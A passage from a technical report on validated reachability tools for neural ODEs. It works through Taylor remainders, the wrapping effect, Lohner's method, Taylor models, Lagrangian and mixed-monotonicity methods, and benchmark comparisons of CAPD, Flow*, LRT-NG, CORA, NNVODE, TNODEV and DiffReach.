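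The solver can also choose the box first and then fit the step to it, as Zhang and Yap do. In the simplest version of their method, the solver widens X₀ by a chosen ε in every direction, bounds the speed on the widened box by M, and takes a step of at most ε/M. With ε = 0.11, the box is [0.29, 0.61], the speed is at most 0.2062, and the step can be as long as 0.53.

A failed test shows only that the guess was bad or the step too long. Solvers such as CAPD and VNODE then try again with a shorter step, but *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* (2016) notes that these solvers can fail even at the shortest step they allow. A script that turns a failed run into an empty list of successors makes the abstraction unsound. While a cell has no enclosure, the safe choice is to give it transitions to every cell, including the overflow cells.

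### Making the truncation error part of the answer

B is too wide to serve as the end set, so the second half of the step uses a Taylor series in time. Define the coefficients by

f^[0](x) = x and f^[i](x) = (1/i)·J_(i−1)(x)·f(x),

where J_(i−1) is the Jacobian of f^[i−1]. Thus f^[1] is f itself and f^[2] is ½f′f. The exact solution then satisfies

x(h) ∈ x₀ + h·f^[1](x₀) + … + h^(k−1)·f^[k−1](x₀) + h^k·f^[k](B).

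An ordinary solver drops the last term. By Taylor's theorem, each component of the term's exact value is the matching component of h^k·f^[k], evaluated at the trajectory's state at some unknown time during the step. This time can differ between components, as noted in the previous section, but the first half of the step proved that the trajectory stays in B throughout. Evaluating the term over all of B with interval arithmetic therefore bounds every component.

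With k = 2, the formula is an Euler step plus a remainder. For the cell [0.4, 0.5]:

1. The Euler step gives [0.4850, 0.5966], as before.
2. On B, f′ lies in [0.056, 0.284] and f lies in [0.1699, 0.2062]. Their product lies in about [0.009, 0.059].
3. Multiplying by h²/2 = 0.125 gives a remainder of about [0.001, 0.007].
4. The sum, with a few more digits and outward rounding, is [0.486, 0.604].

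This interval contains the exact end set, [0.4906, 0.6001], and reaches the cell [0.6, 0.7], so it recovers the transition that the plain Euler step missed. It is also narrower than the interval [0.476, 0.606] from the Euler error bound, mainly because the remainder is positive and the lower end no longer has to move down.

More terms give a tighter enclosure. With k = 3 and exact ranges, it is [0.4899, 0.6007]. The cell [0.5, 0.6] needs more accuracy because its end set is only about 0.0001 away from the cell. At k = 3 its enclosure starts at 0.5999, which adds a self-loop to the abstraction that the exact flow doesn't have. At k = 4 the enclosure starts at 0.6001 and the self-loop disappears. Both abstractions are sound, but the higher-order one is smaller.

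### Taylor coefficients through tanh layers

Automatic differentiation computes the Taylor coefficients numerically, one order at a time, by applying simple rules at each layer of the trained network. This avoids repeatedly differentiating the network symbolically.

Let z be the input of a tanh neuron and y = tanh(z) its output, and let z_j and y_j be their Taylor coefficients in time. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², so dy/dt = (1 − y²)·dz/dt. Writing s for 1 − y² and matching powers of t gives

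s₀ = 1 − y₀², and s_j = −(y₀y_j + y₁y_(j−1) + … + y_j y₀) for j ≥ 1,

y_j = (1/j)·(z₁s_(j−1) + 2z₂s_(j−2) + … + j·z_j s₀).

A linear layer acts on each Taylor coefficient as it acts on ordinary values, except that its bias is added only to the coefficient with index 0. One pass through all the layers therefore turns the first j coefficients of the state into the first j coefficients of the velocity. Since dx/dt = f(x), dividing the last of these velocity coefficients by j gives the next coefficient of the state. The solver then repeats the pass with j + 1 coefficients.

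In the running example, the neuron's input is the state, so z_j = x_j and

x_(j+1) = (−x_j + 1.5y_j)/(j + 1).

From x₀ = 0.5, the first pass gives y₀ ≈ 0.46212 and the velocity x₁ ≈ 0.19318. The second pass gives y₁ = x₁s₀ ≈ 0.15192 and x₂ = ½f′f ≈ 0.01735. The third gives x₃ ≈ −0.0057. To evaluate the remainder, the solver runs the same recurrence with the interval B in place of 0.5.

The recurrence exists because the derivative of tanh is a polynomial in tanh. *Expressivity of Quadratic Neural ODEs* (2025) uses the same property and lists arctan and softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), as other activations that solve a quadratic differential equation. Both have similar recurrences.

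For large networks, the main difficulties are computation time and loose enclosures, not algebra. Each new order needs another pass, and running the passes on intervals introduces the dependency problem at every layer. Gruenbacher and colleagues chose low-order formulas for their tool because they judged that high orders would take too much computation for high-dimensional systems. At low order, however, the enclosures in several of their benchmarks grew until they were useless, and they report similar behaviour from other tools.

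### The wrapping effect

If the sampling time τ is too long for one step, the solver takes several, and each step starts from the previous step's enclosure. This works well in one dimension, since the image of an interval is an interval. In two or more dimensions, the image of a box is usually tilted or curved, and enclosing it in an axis-aligned box adds states that no trajectory reaches. The next step propagates these extra states and adds more.

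*Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) illustrates the problem with an idealised pendulum, described by dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x. These equations rotate the plane at a constant speed without stretching it. If each step rotates a square by 45 degrees and then encloses it in the smallest upright square, the width grows by a factor of √2 per step. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed square is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area.

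Smaller steps make this worse. A step that turns the square by an angle θ multiplies its width by cos θ + sin θ. As the steps get smaller, the growth factor over a full turn approaches e^(2π), about 535. Better local accuracy can't help, because every step in this example is already exact.

Enclosures grow less in an abstraction than in a long simulation, because each transition starts from a cell and the solver only has to reach τ. For the pendulum with τ = 0.5, the enclosure widens by a factor of at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, while the smallest axis-aligned box around the exact end set is already 1.36 times as wide as the cell. If the system turned ten times as fast, the limit would be e⁵ ≈ 148, so models with fast internal rotation need one of the remedies below.

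### Lohner's method: let the box turn

Rudolf Lohner's remedy is to keep the set in a coordinate system that moves with the flow. The solver describes the set after step j as

X_j = {c_j + Q_j r : r in R_j},

where c_j is a centre point, R_j is a small upright box around zero and Q_j is a matrix that turns the box.

For the next step, the solver applies the Taylor polynomial to the centre and uses the mean-value theorem for everything else. Let A be an interval matrix that contains the polynomial's Jacobian at every state in the set, and let E contain the remainder and the other small errors. The new set is the new centre plus A·Q_j·R_j + E. The solver then picks a new matrix Q_(j+1) and converts to the new coordinates:

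R_(j+1) = (Q_(j+1)⁻¹·A·Q_j)·R_j + Q_(j+1)⁻¹·E.

For the pendulum, A is a rotation. If Q rotates with it, the matrix in brackets is the identity and the box doesn't grow.

Lohner's method factorises the midpoint of A·Q_j into an orthogonal matrix and a triangular one (a QR factorisation) and uses the orthogonal matrix as Q_(j+1). Its columns are at right angles, so its inverse stays small. If the midpoint itself were used, its columns would become nearly parallel when the flow squeezes the set, and its inverse would become huge and magnify E. Gruenbacher and colleagues sort the columns before factorising so that the longest edge of the set comes first, because the factorisation preserves the direction of the first column exactly.

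Any invertible Q gives a valid enclosure, so the solver can compute the factorisation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic as long as it encloses the inverse rigorously. Throughout these tools, non-rigorous calculations guide choices that don't affect soundness. For example, the program of Gruenbacher and colleagues chooses its step length from a trial calculation that ignores truncation error. This is safe because the final enclosure doesn't use the trial result.

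CAPD, a library for computer-assisted proofs about dynamical systems, and VNODE-LP both implement Lohner's method. The method still encloses the set in a box, though a rotated one, so it can't match the shape of a curved set.

### Taylor models: remember where each state started

A Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an error interval, can enclose a curved set. In reachability analysis, the polynomial's variables are the starting state's coordinates and the time since the step began. The enclosure therefore preserves how each state depends on the starting state, and interval arithmetic applies only to what the polynomial leaves out.

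In the INTLAB demonstration, subtracting a Taylor model from itself gives exactly 0 because the polynomials cancel. When multiplication produces terms above the chosen degree, the software adds their range to the error interval. In one example with a degree limit of 7, the term −3x₁⁴x₂⁶ adds [−3, 0]. The demonstration also applies a nonlinear map to a square four times. The Taylor model follows the curved image closely, while the upright box and the polytope of affine arithmetic (a method that tracks only linear dependence) are much too large.

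Flow* is the best-known reachability tool based on Taylor models. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, describe one step of this method:

1. Apply the operation T from the Picard proof to polynomials several times, dropping terms above a set degree. This gives a candidate p for the flow, without any guarantee.
2. Guess an error interval I₀ and apply T to p + I₀.
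3. Subtract p from the result and call the interval that remains I₁. If I₁ ⊆ I₀, then p + I₀ contains the exact solution, and repeating the operation may shrink the error further.
4. Otherwise, enlarge I₀ and try again.

This applies the Picard test to a thin layer around a good approximation instead of to a whole box. For the pendulum, p just rotates the starting coordinates, so the set itself has no wrapping. The error interval is still a box that the solver has to carry from step to step, and tools need extra techniques, similar to Lohner's, to keep it from growing.

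The drawback is that the polynomials can have many terms. A polynomial of degree 4 in 12 variables has up to 1,820 coefficients, and the model needs one such polynomial for each state variable. Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, avoids this by allowing only linear terms and a restricted set of quadratic ones. The storage then grows with the square of the dimension, and the calculation suits a graphics processor.

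### Lagrangian methods: follow one trajectory and bound the stretch

Lagrangian methods start with a ball of radius δ around x₀, follow the trajectory from x₀, and bound how far the other trajectories can stray from it. If the gradient of the flow map, F = ∂φ_t/∂x, has norm at most Λ everywhere in the ball, then by the mean-value inequality, every end state lies within Λδ of φ_t(x₀). Cyranka, Islam and colleagues (2017) built the tool LRT on this theorem in *Lagrangian Reachabililty* and call Λ the stretching factor.

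The gradient F satisfies dF/dt = f′(x)·F, starting from the identity matrix. LRT used CAPD to enclose the solution over the whole ball. For the pendulum, F is a rotation, so Λ = 1 and the ball doesn't grow.

In the running example, f′ is at most 0.284 on B, so Λ is at most e^(0.5·0.284) ≈ 1.153. The centre of the cell moves from 0.45 to about 0.5461, and the radius grows from 0.05 to less than 0.058. The resulting interval is about [0.488, 0.604], almost the same as the one from the Taylor step. This calculation treats the centre's end point as exact, but a real tool must enclose that point too.

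A ball encloses a set well if the set stays round. If the flow stretches the set in one direction and squeezes it in another, the ball's radius must still cover the longest direction, so the ball is too wide in the others. The LRT tools therefore measure distance in a weighted norm, whose balls are ellipsoids, and change the norm as the set evolves.

Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Reachtubes*, made three changes in the next version, LRT-NG.

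- LRT chose the norm to minimise the stretching factor, which doesn't necessarily give the smallest set. LRT-NG uses a formula that minimises the ellipsoid's volume. In effect, it reshapes the ellipsoid with the linearised flow at the centre.
- To enclose the next gradient, the tool needs a box around the current set. LRT-NG intersects the ellipsoid with an ordinary ball before drawing this box, which makes the box smaller.
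- LRT carried its centre forward as a box, which suffered from wrapping. LRT-NG restarts from the midpoint at every step and adds the midpoint's possible error to the radius.

### Where the tools blow up on neural models

Gruenbacher and colleagues tested LRT-NG, CAPD and Flow* on two models of a cart balancing a pole, each controlled by a continuous-time neural network. In each model, the cart-pole system and controller together have 12 state variables. With a neural ODE as the controller, LRT-NG produced a tube up to time 1, while neither CAPD nor Flow* got past 0.135. With a liquid time-constant network, a related design whose response speed depends on its input, LRT-NG reached 0.57, while CAPD's tube blew up before 0.33 and Flow*'s before 0.29.

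The experiment shows that LRT-NG can follow one very small set through a neural model for longer than the other tools, but this is far from abstracting the model's whole state space. The starting sets had a radius of 0.0001, and the run to time 1 took 100,000 steps of 0.00001. The tube's average volume in that run was 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷. A 12-dimensional cube of that volume has sides of about 0.006, some 30 times the diameter of the starting set. Covering a region one unit wide in every dimension with cells 0.0002 wide would take about 10⁴⁴ cells.

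The ranking of the tools also varies on the conventional benchmarks. On the Brusselator, a two-dimensional model of a chemical reaction, the enclosure blew up before time 10 with Flow*, at 19.1 with CAPD and at 22.6 with LRT-NG. On a model of a heart cell with a starting radius of 0.001, LRT-NG's enclosure blew up first and Flow*'s stayed tight to the end. With a radius of 0.0001, LRT-NG's was the tightest. CAPD was much faster than both. Anyone building an abstraction therefore has reason to try more than one tool on a few representative cells of the abstraction, at their actual size, before choosing one.

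These methods eventually fail on chaotic systems because the true set itself grows exponentially. *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* reports that CAPD's enclosure of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model, blew up after 25 time units in double precision.

Bournez and colleagues argue that verifiers slow down with longer integration times because of the problem's computational complexity, and that no better solver can remove the effect. Their hardness results support this for the worst case, where the network can encode an arbitrary computation. They don't show that the tube of a particular trained network must blow up. Wrapping also causes blow-up, but it is avoidable and unrelated to the problem's complexity.

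Splitting the starting set is often the simplest way to tighten an enclosure. In one test by Shen and Chou, splitting it into eight pieces reduced the volume of the computed set from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. On long runs of a simulated quadrotor with a neural controller, splitting lowered the share of runs with unstable enclosures, which give no useful answer, from 42% to 24%.

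Another way to avoid wrapping is to optimise over sampled trajectories, as Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020) do in *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*. Their successor tool, GoTube, works similarly. The bounds from both methods hold only with a stated confidence.

### Solvers that are guaranteed to finish

For decades, validated solvers guaranteed that any set they returned was correct, but not that they would return one. Users had to tune the step size, the order and the shape of the sets by hand. Zhang and Yap gave the first algorithm in such a general setting that provably halts whenever the solutions exist. The user supplies only the starting box, the time and the accuracy ε. If the enclosure is too wide, the algorithm refines all the earlier steps before it continues.

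Part of the improvement comes from a sharper measure of how trajectories separate. The bounds in the previous section used the factor e^(Lτ), where L is a Lipschitz constant and can't be negative. Zhang and Yap use e^(μτ), where μ is the logarithmic norm, the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the Jacobian over the enclosing box. μ is 0 for the pendulum and negative where trajectories converge. On B in the running example, μ is 0.284, which gave the factor of 1.153, while L = 1 would have given 1.65.

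In *Taylor Tube Method for Validated IVP*, Zhang and Yap cover the end set to within ε with many small boxes. A single box can't always do this, because the smallest axis-aligned box around a tilted set may be too large. Small boxes are also useful for an abstraction because they touch fewer cells that the true set misses.

However, the method is slow to use on many cells. On the two-dimensional Van der Pol oscillator, a run with a starting box 0.2 wide, a time of 2 and ε = 0.01 required about 34 seconds and 4,100 boxes. The published tests cover two- and three-dimensional systems, none of them neural. For now, the algorithm is most useful for small models, or for the few cells where a faster tool fails.

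### Why ReLU networks break high-order remainders

The Taylor formula with remainder f^[k] needs f to have k − 1 continuous derivatives. A tanh network has derivatives of every order, but a ReLU network, built from max(0, z), is linear on each of many regions and has kinks where the regions meet. When a trajectory crosses a kink, its velocity is continuous but its acceleration jumps.

Automatic differentiation doesn't detect this, because it typically returns 0 for the second derivative of ReLU, which is right everywhere except at the kink. Take dx/dt = 1 + ReLU(x) with x(0) = −0.25 and step size h = 0.5. The state rises at speed 1 until it reaches 0 at time 0.25, then accelerates and ends at e^0.25 − 1 ≈ 0.2840. The box B = [−0.25, 0.5] passes the Picard test, but the formula with k = 3, using 0 for the second derivative, gives [0.25, 0.28125], which doesn't contain the exact solution.

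The low-order parts of the method still apply. The Picard test requires only that f be Lipschitz. The formula with k = 2 is also valid if the solver uses the interval [0, 1] for the derivative of ReLU wherever its input may be 0, because the acceleration then stays within the computed bounds even when it jumps. In the example, this gives [0.25, 0.4375], which is sound but wide.

A better option is to bound the network without differentiating it. On B, the line with slope 2/3 gives

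(2/3)x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (2/3)x + 1/6.

The model is therefore a linear equation plus an unknown disturbance between 0 and 1/6. Linear equations have exact solutions, and this one gives [0.244, 0.344]. Intersecting this interval with the previous result shows that the end state lies in [0.25, 0.344], which is about half as wide as the k = 2 enclosure.

Neural network verifiers automate this for many layers. CROWN, which Shen and Chou use, works backwards from the output to find linear functions that bound the whole network from above and below on a given box. DiffReach gives both bounds the same slope, so together they form a linear Taylor model. Earlier tools that combined CROWN with Taylor models usually reduced the set to a box before passing it to the network, which discarded the dependence on the starting state.

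The gap between the two lines shrinks only when the box does, so raising the Taylor order in time can't remove it. ReLU models need smaller cells or splitting to get the tighter enclosures that extra Taylor terms give for tanh. Another option is to replace ReLU with a smooth function such as ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, which differs from it by at most ln 2/β. The builder carries that difference through the later layers to get a velocity error δ, then adds the margin from the previous section. A large β keeps the difference small but makes the high derivatives large.

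*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* points out that mixed-integer linear programming can answer questions about piecewise linear networks exactly, while smooth networks have no such general method. This gives ReLU one advantage in the Picard test, because a builder can compute the exact range of f on B for a small ReLU network but usually only an over-approximation for a tanh network.

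## Choosing among other deterministic reachability tools

Building an abstraction requires one enclosure per cell, so a tool may have to run thousands of times. Interval Taylor solvers are accurate but become slow when the network is large or the state has many dimensions. Several other deterministic tools (those whose bounds hold without a confidence level) use simpler sets or network bounds that take less computation. Some of them do not account for numerical integration error, so an abstraction built with them can lack transitions that the system can make.

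### Zonotopes in CORA, NNVODE and NNV 2.0

CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis, represents sets as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_m called generators, and it contains every point

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_m g_m, with each β_i between −1 and 1.

A box is a zonotope with one generator along each axis. Multiplying a zonotope's centre and generators by a matrix gives its exact image under that linear map, so the rotating pendulum of the previous section causes no wrapping.

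For a nonlinear model, CORA treats the network like any other formula for the velocity and linearizes it in every integration step:

1. Replace f by its linear approximation at a point p near the current set.
2. Bound the difference between f and this approximation over a set that contains the trajectories during the step. The bound comes from the second derivatives of f.
3. Solve the linear equation with a matrix exponential, treating the difference as an unknown disturbance, and add the disturbance's effect to the result.

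In the running example, the trajectories from [0.4, 0.5] stay in [0.4, 0.61] for half a time unit. Linearizing at 0.5 gives the velocity 0.1932 + 0.1797(x − 0.5), and the true velocity on [0.4, 0.61] is lower by at most 0.0070. Solving the linear equation with this error included gives about [0.488, 0.601]. This is slightly tighter than the second-order Taylor enclosure, [0.486, 0.604], and touches the same three cells as the exact end set.

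The result includes the linearization error and the truncated part of the exponential series, so it encloses the exact flow, apart from rounding error. The linearization error grows with the square of the distance from p, so the method works best with small cells and short steps. CORA also offers polynomial zonotopes, which can follow curved sets but take longer to compute.

NNVODE, a tool built by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, passes nonlinear neural ODEs to CORA. They compared four of CORA's methods on a damped oscillator model. With fixed settings, zonotopes took 34 seconds and polynomial zonotopes took 202 seconds. The versions that tune the settings automatically each took over 570 seconds. When the model had two extra state dimensions, only the fixed-setting zonotopes finished within two hours. The computed sets differed little in size, so the team used fixed-setting zonotopes from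 then on. They assume smooth activations such as tanh inside the differential equation, and allow ReLU only in the ordinary layers around it.

NNVODE uses star sets for linear neural ODEs and for ordinary layers. A star set is like a zonotope, except that its coefficients can satisfy any list of linear inequalities, so it can represent any bounded convex polytope. The flow of a linear neural ODE is φ_τ(x) = Mx + c, where M and c come from a matrix exponential, so NNVODE can compute the end set exactly, without integration error. A tube still has to cover the times between the start and the end. NNV 2.0, a general neural network verifier, now includes NNVODE's methods.

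### Mixed monotonicity in TIRA and TNODEV

If raising one coordinate of the state never lowers the velocity of any other coordinate, then the trajectories from the lowest and highest corners of a box bound all the trajectories from that box, and two simulations are enough. Few networks have this property. Mixed monotonicity extends the idea to systems whose velocity has an increasing part and a decreasing part. Coogan's *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems* is a tutorial on it.

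TIRA, a toolbox for interval reachability, implements the method, and the verifier TNODEV uses it by default. It has three steps.

1. **Tube.** Enclose the reachable tube with another tool (TNODEV uses CORA), then bound every entry of the Jacobian over that enclosure with interval arithmetic.
2. **Decomposition function.** Construct a function g(x, x̂) that equals f(x) when x̂ = x. Its i-th component must never decrease when another coordinate x_j of the first argument rises, and never increase when any coordinate of the second argument rises.
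3. **Embedding.** Solve a differential equation in 2n dimensions, dl/dt = g(l, u) and du/dt = g(u, l), starting with l at the lowest corner of the cell and u at the highest. The end set lies in the box from l(τ) to u(τ).

The signs of the Jacobian entries determine g. If f_i rises with x_j throughout the tube, g_i uses x_j, and if f_i falls with x_j, g_i uses x̂_j. If ∂f_i/∂x_j ranges from −a to b, with 0 < a ≤ b, g_i uses x_j and adds the correction a·(x_j − x̂_j). This correction gives g_i's partial derivatives the required signs and vanishes when x̂ = x, but it makes the box looser.

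In one dimension there are no other coordinates, so the embedding is just two copies of the original equation, as in the earlier calculation that followed the two ends of a cell. The bounds are looser for the pendulum, dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x. The lower bound on y has to use the upper bound on x, so the width in each direction grows at a rate equal to the width in the other. The width of a square cell therefore grows by a factor of e^t, or about 535 over a full turn. Repeated boxing causes the same growth in the limit of small steps, and a more accurate solver can't reduce it.

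The comparison argument also requires the Jacobian bounds to hold throughout the box between l and u. This box can extend beyond the tube over which step 1 computed the bounds, and they may not hold there. A simple remedy is to enclose the tube in a box and move any state outside that box to the nearest point in it before evaluating the network.

The method requires f to have a bounded derivative but not a second derivative, so it can in principle handle ReLU. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) applies the idea to feedforward networks with any Lipschitz activation. The user supplies the activation, its derivative, and the points where the derivative is smallest and largest. For a ReLU neural ODE, however, the builder would also need a tube from a tool that accepts ReLU. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network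 Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) builds the embedding for systems with neural controllers from a network verifier's bounds.

### Does TNODEV enclose its solver's error?

Sayed and colleagues write that TNODEV solves the embedding "with a numerical ODE solver". They name no solver or tolerance, and the method they describe does not bound the solver's error. They prove a soundness theorem for linear neural ODEs, where TNODEV uses a matrix exponential instead of an ODE solver. For nonlinear models, the theory covers only the exact solution of the embedding, so the box TNODEV computes is not proven to enclose the reachable set.

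This can lose a transition, as ten Euler steps did earlier for the cell [0.4, 0.5]. A more accurate solver can still lose one whenever an end set crosses a cell edge by less than the solver's error.

In higher dimensions the embedding is usually loose, and the slack may well be larger than the solver's error. But if raising one coordinate never lowers another's velocity, both corners of the box follow real trajectories and there is no slack. It seems reasonable to treat TNODEV's SAFE verdict as good numerical evidence when the margin is large, and as unproved otherwise. Its FALSIFIED verdict comes from ordinary simulation and calls for the same caution if the simulated trajectory barely violates the property.

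Any of three changes would repair the method.

- **Validate the integration.** A validated solver can enclose the solution of the embedding, and the builder then takes the lowest value of l and the highest value of u. The embedding starts from a single point, so wrapping is less of a problem than it is for a whole cell. Auer, Gillner and Alexandre dit Sandretto, in *Towards a Set-Based IVP Solver for ODEs on the GPU*, propose a verified interval solver for graphics processors, which might suit a job with thousands of cells.
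- **Widen the box.** The Euler error bound from earlier in the report applies to the embedding too, with constants L and M computed for the embedding rather than for f.
- **Use the solver only to guess.** Any curves l(t) and u(t) that start at the corners of the cell and satisfy dl/dt ≤ g(l, u) and du/dt ≥ g(u, l) are valid bounds. The builder can draw broken lines near the solver's output, tilt them slightly outwards, and check the inequalities on each piece with interval arithmetic.

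The last repair is easy to try on the running example. The velocity increases with x in this region, so a line whose slope equals the velocity at its upper end rises at least as fast as the trajectory. Ten such lines, each covering 0.05 time units, lead from 0.5 to just under 0.6005, which is a proved upper bound only 0.0004 above the exact value.

### Propagating only the boundary

The flow map of a Lipschitz neural ODE is a homeomorphism, meaning that it is continuous and has a continuous inverse, which comes from running the equation backwards. It therefore maps the boundary of a set to the boundary of the set's image. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to reduce computation by analysing the boundary of the starting set rather than the whole set. The method splits the boundary into pieces, encloses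 the image of each piece with an existing tool, and checks that all the images are safe.

Liang and colleagues require the safe set to be simply connected, which means that every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the set. This is enough in two dimensions but not in three or more. The space around a spherical obstacle is simply connected, because a loop can slip off the sphere, but the image of a cell's boundary can still surround the obstacle, and then some trajectories from inside the cell hit it. The safe set must therefore have no enclosed holes. Their examples, such as boxes, ellipsoids and convex polyhedra, all meet this stronger condition.

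An abstraction needs the whole end set, not just its boundary. If an end set covers a five-by-five block of cells, its boundary touches only the outer 16, so a program that records only those cells misses the other nine. Liang and colleagues describe a remedy in a related setting, where the result must pass through further network layers. They cover the boundary's image with a filled set, such as a box or a convex polytope, that also contains the interior.

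Their test on a two-dimensional spiral used CORA with a starting square one unit wide and a time horizon of 6. CORA proved safety in 221 seconds when the square's boundary was split into 16 pieces. Splitting the full square into 16 pieces was inconclusive, and the proof took 49 pieces and 671 seconds. Each piece took about 14 seconds in both cases, so the boundary method was faster only because it needed fewer pieces.

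This advantage depends on the cell being large enough to need splitting. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, so a small cell that could be handled in one run takes 2n runs instead. In Sayed's tests on the spiral, CORA took 20 seconds on the full starting set and 71 seconds on the set's boundary. On a five-dimensional model, the times were 13 and 109 seconds. The boundary runs did give tighter sets. The method encloses integration error only if the tool that propagates the faces does.

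### Taylor models with linear network bounds in DiffReach

DiffReach (Shen and Chou, 2026) propagates the restricted Taylor models described in the previous section. It bounds a network with CROWN, which normally accepts only a box as input. To avoid reducing the current set to a box, DiffReach writes each state as c + Az + r, where z holds the original coordinates and time, and r is the error term. It adds this formula to the front of the network as an extra layer. CROWN can then take a box of values for z and r as input, and its bounds keep their dependence on z. If the Taylor model has quadratic terms, DiffReach first replaces them with an interval, which loses little precision when the step is short.

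DiffReach validates each step with the Picard test, so its result accounts for integration error but not rounding error. It took 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor with 12 state variables, and 0.20 seconds over 100 steps for a swarm of six coupled quadrotors with 72 variables. In the swarm's position coordinates, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times the size of the sets reached by 100,000 simulations. The result was looser for a ten-joint arm with 40 variables. The computed horizontal range of the arm's tip was 0.84, compared with 0.48 in simulation, and splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced the computed range only to 0.74.

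Shen and Chou also compared DiffReach with immrax, a tool that uses interval analysis and mixed monotonicity. On a quadrotor, immrax was slightly faster, but up to 95% of its tubes overflowed to infinite size. Even after they split each starting set into 64 pieces, its bounds remained much looser than DiffReach's. The test used the quadrotor's known equations rather than a neural ODE, so it is weak evidence of how the tools' bounds on networks compare.

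Because DiffReach is differentiable, its users can also train a model to have small reachable sets. Shen and Chou did this for a neural ODE that predicts how a robot pushes an object. The sets became much tighter, and the model lost a little accuracy. This option isn't available to someone who has to abstract an existing network without retraining it.

### Replacing the network with a simpler one

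The neural abstractions of Abate and colleagues, described earlier for known physical systems, can also simplify a large neural ODE. The builder trains a small ReLU network to approximate f, proves a bound ε on the velocity error throughout the region, and treats that error as a disturbance. The simpler model then covers every original trajectory that stays in the region.

After each round of training, Abate and colleagues use a solver for logical formulas to search the whole region for a state where the error exceeds ε. If the solver finds one, they add this state and some nearby points to the training data and train again. Once the bound holds, they turn the model into a hybrid automaton, which is possible because a ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many polyhedra. The automaton switches between linear equations as it crosses from one polyhedron to the next, and the tool SpaceEx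 propagates sets through it. The integration error then depends on how SpaceEx solves the linear equations.

The approach performed comparably to Flow*, the Taylor-model tool from the previous section, on standard nonlinear models with at most three state variables. It also worked on models that are not Lipschitz, which Flow* can't handle. However, the number of linear pieces can become too large. In the running example, 16 pieces of width 0.25 give an error of at most 0.0090, which widens an end set by about 0.006 on each side for τ = 0.5. On a grid in n dimensions, the same spacing would need 16ⁿ pieces. Training places the pieces where they help most, but Abate and colleagues note that tools for hybrid automata rarely handle more than about a hundred discrete states.

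### The 2022 comparison

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared NNVODE with Flow*, JuliaReach (a reachability library written in Julia) and the statistical tool GoTube. All ran on the same desktop computer with a limit of two hours per computation. The team tried three to five settings for each tool and kept the best result, noting that they were not experts in every tool. The deterministic tools took the following times on nonlinear models:

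| Model and time span | NNVODE | JuliaReach | Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral, 2 states, 10 s | 47.4 s | 58.9 s | Timed out |
| Fixed-point attractor, 5 states, 10 s | 7.5 s | 28.4 s | Timed out |
| Cart-pole, 12 states, 2 s | 834.7 s | 35.5 s | Timed out |

The spiral time is for the smallest of three starting sets. On the two larger starting sets, JuliaReach was slightly faster than NNVODE. JuliaReach also computed the smallest reachable sets on all the nonlinear models, so it was the stronger tool overall in this test, especially on the cart-pole. Flow* was fastest on the linear spiral, at about 4 seconds.

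These results are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe the tools' 2022 versions, with limited tuning. The timeouts also don't show that Flow* fails on every neural ODE. Flow* needs a separate equation written out for each state variable, whereas NNVODE accepts matrix products. A different encoding or better settings might have helped Flow*.

### Mixed monotonicity against CORA and NNV 2.0

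Sayed's 2025 comparison used the spiral and the five-dimensional attractor. Mixed monotonicity took 0.66 seconds on the spiral, against 19.6 for CORA and 17.3 for NNV 2.0. On the attractor it took 0.83 seconds, against 13.2 and 12.0. It was therefore about 30 and 26 times faster on the spiral, and 16 and 14 times faster on the attractor. (Sayed quotes speed-ups of 25 and 6 on the spiral and 131 over CORA on the attractor, but those figures involve boundary-only runs.)

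Restarting the embedding at intermediate times raised the spiral's running time to 63 seconds and left the tightness unchanged. The unchanged tightness is expected, because restarting a differential equation from its current state doesn't change its solution. Restarts can help only if the builder also computes new Jacobian bounds for each shorter tube.

The 2026 comparison by Sayed and colleagues used the same two models. They measured each set by the side of a cube with the same volume, using the surrounding box in the case of NNV 2.0:

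| Tool | Spiral: side | Spiral: time | Attractor: side | Attractor: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNODEV | 2.031 | 0.30 s | 0.030 | 0.32 s |
| NNV 2.0 | 0.507 | 4.20 s | 0.040 | 2.16 s |
| CORA | 0.467 | 24.99 s | 0.022 | 12.34 s |

On the spiral, which rotates, TNODEV's box has sides about four times as long as those of the other sets, so it would touch roughly 16 times as many cells in a fine two-dimensional grid. But on the attractor, TNODEV gave a tighter result than NNV 2.0 in much less time.

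The speed-ups may not hold for a complete run. TNODEV can't start without a tube, which it gets from CORA. Sayed and colleagues don't state whether their times include computing the tube, and 0.30 seconds is too short to include a CORA run like the one in the table, which took 25 seconds. A CORA run also produces a sound enclosure of the end set, so mixed monotonicity saves time only if a quick, rough tube is good enough for the Jacobian bounds.

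TNODEV can compensate for loose boxes by splitting the starting set. On the 12-dimensional cart-pole, with a starting box 0.0002 wide, it reached a SAFE verdict in 2.7 minutes with 1,019 pieces when it split the widest dimension each time. When it instead chose the dimension by its width multiplied by the size of its Jacobian entries, it needed 32 pieces and 56 seconds. The second rule could also help a builder who splits a cell to tighten its end set.

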